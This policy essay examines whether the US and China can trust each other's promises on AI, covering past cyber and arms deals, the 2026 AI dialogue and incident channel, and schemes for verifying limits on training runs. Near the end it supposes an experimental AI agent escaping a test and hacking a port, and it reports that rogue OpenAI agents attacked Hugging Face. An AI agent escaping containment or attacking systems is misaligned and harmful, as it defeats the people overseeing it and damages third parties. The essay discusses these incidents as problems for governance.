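
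The first Trump administration initially kept the arrangement going. Trump and Xi set up a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue in April 2017, according to the White House, and that October the two governments said they would continue to carry out the 2015 agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology service providers and their customers. American officials called the campaign a breach of the agreement, and Beijing denied the accusation.

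Part of the dispute comes from the agreement's wording. A company can usually establish that someone copied its designs, but whether the theft broke the agreement depends on its purpose and on whether a government knowingly helped. The agreement allowed stealing an aircraft engine design for China's air force but not for a Chinese manufacturer, and because of military-civil fusion, the same design could easily serve both.

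Defenders of the agreement can argue that it weakened as relations worsened, and that Beijing had less to lose by hacking once Trump imposed large tariffs in July 2018. This is probably not the full explanation, because the US trade representative had already reported continued intrusions that March. Beijing most likely complied partly and for a time, while it feared sanctions and valued the relationship. That gives little support to an agreement based on goodwill, but it is also evidence against the view that China's promises never affect its conduct.

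Critics more often cite Xi's other statement that day, that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 it had placed missiles on three of its outposts there, which Chinese officials called defensive facilities on Chinese territory. Satellites made the construction easy to see, but Washington could not stop it. Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can respond in a way that the violator would rather avoid.

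### After Lima and Busan

No public evidence suggests that either government has broken the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. That is weak evidence of reliability, because a breach would happen inside command systems that foreigners cannot see. The promise was also easy to keep, since a leader who wants a human to make the decision regardless of what the other country does would keep it at any value of p.

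After the Lima statement, the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk until 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed extending the statement to Britain, France and Russia, and adding more detailed rules on risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use in those systems. Both governments would then have to commit to more than they did in Lima.

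Rare earths are a harder test, because Beijing gives up some leverage by exporting them and buyers can count the shipments. After the Busan meeting, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed export controls on these minerals. In September 2026, American officials were still working to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

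Beijing may have delivered less than it promised, or the White House may have announced more than Beijing offered. China publicly suspended the sweeping controls it had announced in October 2025 but kept a licensing system from that April, so the second explanation seems at least as likely. An AI agreement that each government summarised separately would risk the same dispute, and compliance would be much harder to measure than shipments of ore.

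### Espionage and copied models

American officials also distrust China because they believe it takes technology from American laboratories. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a memo that Chinese organisations were trying to steal the most advanced American AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). One common complaint is about distillation, in which a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains a new model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

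A company can detect distillation by looking for groups of accounts that send unusually many similar questions, though users can hide their location and spread out their requests. It is harder to link the accounts to a competitor, and harder still to show that the competitor acted on an order from Beijing. Distillation violates American AI companies' terms of service, but it is unclear whether the 2015 promise covers it, because the answers come from a service that customers pay to use and the promise applies only to theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports.

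A criminal case gives firmer evidence about espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. To be guilty of economic espionage, a person must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The verdict did not establish that Chinese officials had directed Ding.

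Spying is a poor guide to whether a government will keep an agreement, because states spy on countries with which they have treaties, often to check compliance. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's networks. Theft matters more for its effect on incentives than as evidence of intent. A government that could steal a finished model might appear to hold back while gaining much of the benefit of racing, which would make cheating easier. Better security at American laboratories would therefore protect the companies and make an agreement safer.

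### Chinese reasons to doubt Washington

Chinese officials also have to estimate p, and US history gives them reason to be cautious. China was a party to the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese officials therefore know that an American president may leave an agreement even when compliance has been verified. A presidential understanding on AI would be even easier to abandon, and Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

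American chip policy adds to the doubt. Washington banned, allowed and taxed the H20 within five months. In November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, it tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Shortly before that rule, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports.

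American officials can fairly answer the charge of broken promises by saying that they never promised to relax the controls in exchange for talks. That does less to reassure a Chinese official who thinks Washington wants safety rules that would preserve its lead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, says that China would accept mutual exchanges on incidents and testing but would not simply submit to risk or compliance rules that the United States had written alone.

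Beijing also has to consider whether Washington could keep its own promises. Private companies build the American models, and the Trump administration has opposed most attempts to regulate them. According to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that AI laboratories were responsible for their own systems and could slow down whenever they liked. But an agreement to limit development would require the federal government to make companies comply and let someone check that they had.

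### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

An American model helped restart the talks that the Action Plan had left out. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences, but included no Chinese ones and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Both governments now had reason to worry, Beijing because it could not examine the capability and Washington because others might acquire it.

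Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the dialogue without saying what it would cover. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three main achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers.

This is a natural shared interest, but acting on it would be difficult. The people Bessent had in mind can already download most leading Chinese models. Keeping the most dangerous capabilities from them could require Beijing to stop some of these releases. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry by other means. The US government has also encouraged open models at home.

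American experts disagreed about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, who supports tighter chip controls, wanted safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese development and place modest limits on American AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both proposals premature. They recommended that technical specialists exchange methods for finding and reducing risks, without making either side's conduct depend on the other's. Their proposal needs the least trust, but it is also the weakest against dangers that can be prevented only if one country gives something up.

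Bessent had predicted that the talks would begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September for negotiations on trade, rare earths and AI. National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) names the two men as leaders of the AI discussion, which China's commerce ministry described as the first held under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

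Biden's officials had tried to keep AI risk separate from economic bargaining. The new arrangement gives both subjects to the same two negotiators, who meet often and have more to lose if the relationship breaks down. It also lets either side more easily use safety as leverage in a dispute about minerals or tariffs.

Neither government entered the talks offering to slow down. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that the Trump administration had cited the race with China in flatly rejecting AI companies' calls to do so. China's foreign ministry pushed back against those calls and warned of "fear-mongering". In the terms of the illustration, both had announced that they would race and were looking for ways to make the race less dangerous.

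At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government defined an incident. It was also unclear what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

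*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The official Chinese list of outcomes uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows how readily one government can announce an agreement that the other does not reflect in its own text.

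### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments would next exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, spoke at the same dinner and called for the two countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relationship and manage their differences properly (Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)).

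Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

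The Chinese readout does not contain that understanding. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). It presents human control as Xi's proposal and does not mention weapons or any agreement by Trump.

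| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Both presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |
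| Safeguards, Shenzhen | Minimum guardrails, undefined | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

Readouts leave out a great deal, so China's silence is not a denial. In Lima, Xi had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons, which makes a wider understanding plausible. But the evidence for it is one American official's description, without a joint text or Chinese confirmation. It would be unfair to later accuse Beijing of breaking a promise it has not publicly made.

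The scope is uncertain even in Bessent's version, because he spoke of both "any military decisions" and major operations. For decades, American warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may be too slow. A rule covering all military decisions would forbid using them in that mode. A rule covering only the launch of major operations would allow it, and would also let a general order an attack and leave the choice of every target to software.

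It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. The presidents discussed AI there, but neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account of the trip mentions a separate session of the dialogue, a delegation or an agenda. The two governments kept to their timetable if the presidents' conversation counts as the next exchange.

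Trump ruled out a broader approach during the same visit. He told the Asia-Pacific summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, and that he would block any "globalist regulation" of it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026)). Kratsios had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A promise between two governments fits that position. But Beijing wants a larger role for the United Nations, and two countries alone cannot keep dangerous models from criminals everywhere.

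The 2026 talks changed the 2025 approach less than one might expect. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. No step announced so far requires either country to develop AI more slowly. The talks therefore provide good evidence that the two governments see some shared dangers, but almost none about whether either would keep a promise that set it back in the AI race.

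### How much trust each promise needs

How much trust a government needs depends on how much it would lose from being cheated and whether it could catch the cheating in time. The steps under discussion differ widely on both counts. Neither government has proposed a limit on training in these talks, but the table includes one because researchers have given more thought to how it might be checked.

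| Promise | Trust required | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | Low, since each side chooses what to share | Results, by repeating the tests on models that anyone can download |
| Report serious AI incidents | Moderate, since a report reveals a weakness | Harm that crosses a border, but rarely an accident inside a laboratory |
| Keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Moderate to high, since one careless country could undo the other's work | Public releases, but hardly any private transfers or thefts |
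| Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans | Low, since each side has its own reasons to do so | Very little |
| Keep humans involved in major military operations | High, if autonomous weapons prove faster | Published doctrine and some exercises, but not the software |
| Limit the largest training runs | High | Data centres, chips and training records, if inspectors have access |

The incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an experimental American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese port's computers, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, has warned of this kind of misreading. A quick call from Washington would be fairly believable, because it would admit an embarrassing failure. But a real attacker could make the same call to disguise an attack as an accident.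 Washington would be more convincing if it also handed over technical records and helped shut the agent down.

Such incidents have already happened. When Bessent said that the laboratories were responsible, he was answering a question about rogue OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A channel would be a weak safeguard if officials learned of an escape days later, so each government would need to require its own companies to report escapes quickly. Long before an emergency, each government could check whether the other had adopted such rules.

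Promises about military AI are much harder to verify. A drone that waits for a human order can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Inspectors would need to read the code, which no major power is likely to allow, and to know that the armed forces would use the same code in a war. Even an honest government might meet a requirement for human approval by having an officer approve hundreds of machine recommendations an hour without examining them.

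Large training runs leave more evidence. Satellites can find the data centres, though they are poor at measuring what is inside. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times its lowest, and no image can show whether chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to fill that gap:

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model they are training.
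2. The developer gives inspectors a record of each training run.
3. Inspectors take snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that they match the record, by repeating short stretches of the training.

Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of the whole data centre, because a big training run needs many chips. If 1 per cent of the chips at a declared site were doing forbidden work, and their snapshots showed this, an inspection of 300 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

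The calculation covers only chips the inspectors know about. An agreement would also need an inventory of AI chips, including those Huawei makes in China and those smuggled in. More efficient methods, like DeepSeek's, would let a cheating developer do more with hidden chips. Chinese officials who already distrust Nvidia's chips would also be unlikely to accept an American monitor inside a Chinese data centre. American companies would have similar objections to a Chinese monitor, so the two governments would probably have to design the equipment together or let each other take it apart.

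None of these mechanisms exist between the two countries, and building them would take years of technical contact, which the new dialogue has barely begun. The countries could start with a smaller step, such as separately testing the same open model and comparing results. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and each would learn whether the other's specialists report what they find.
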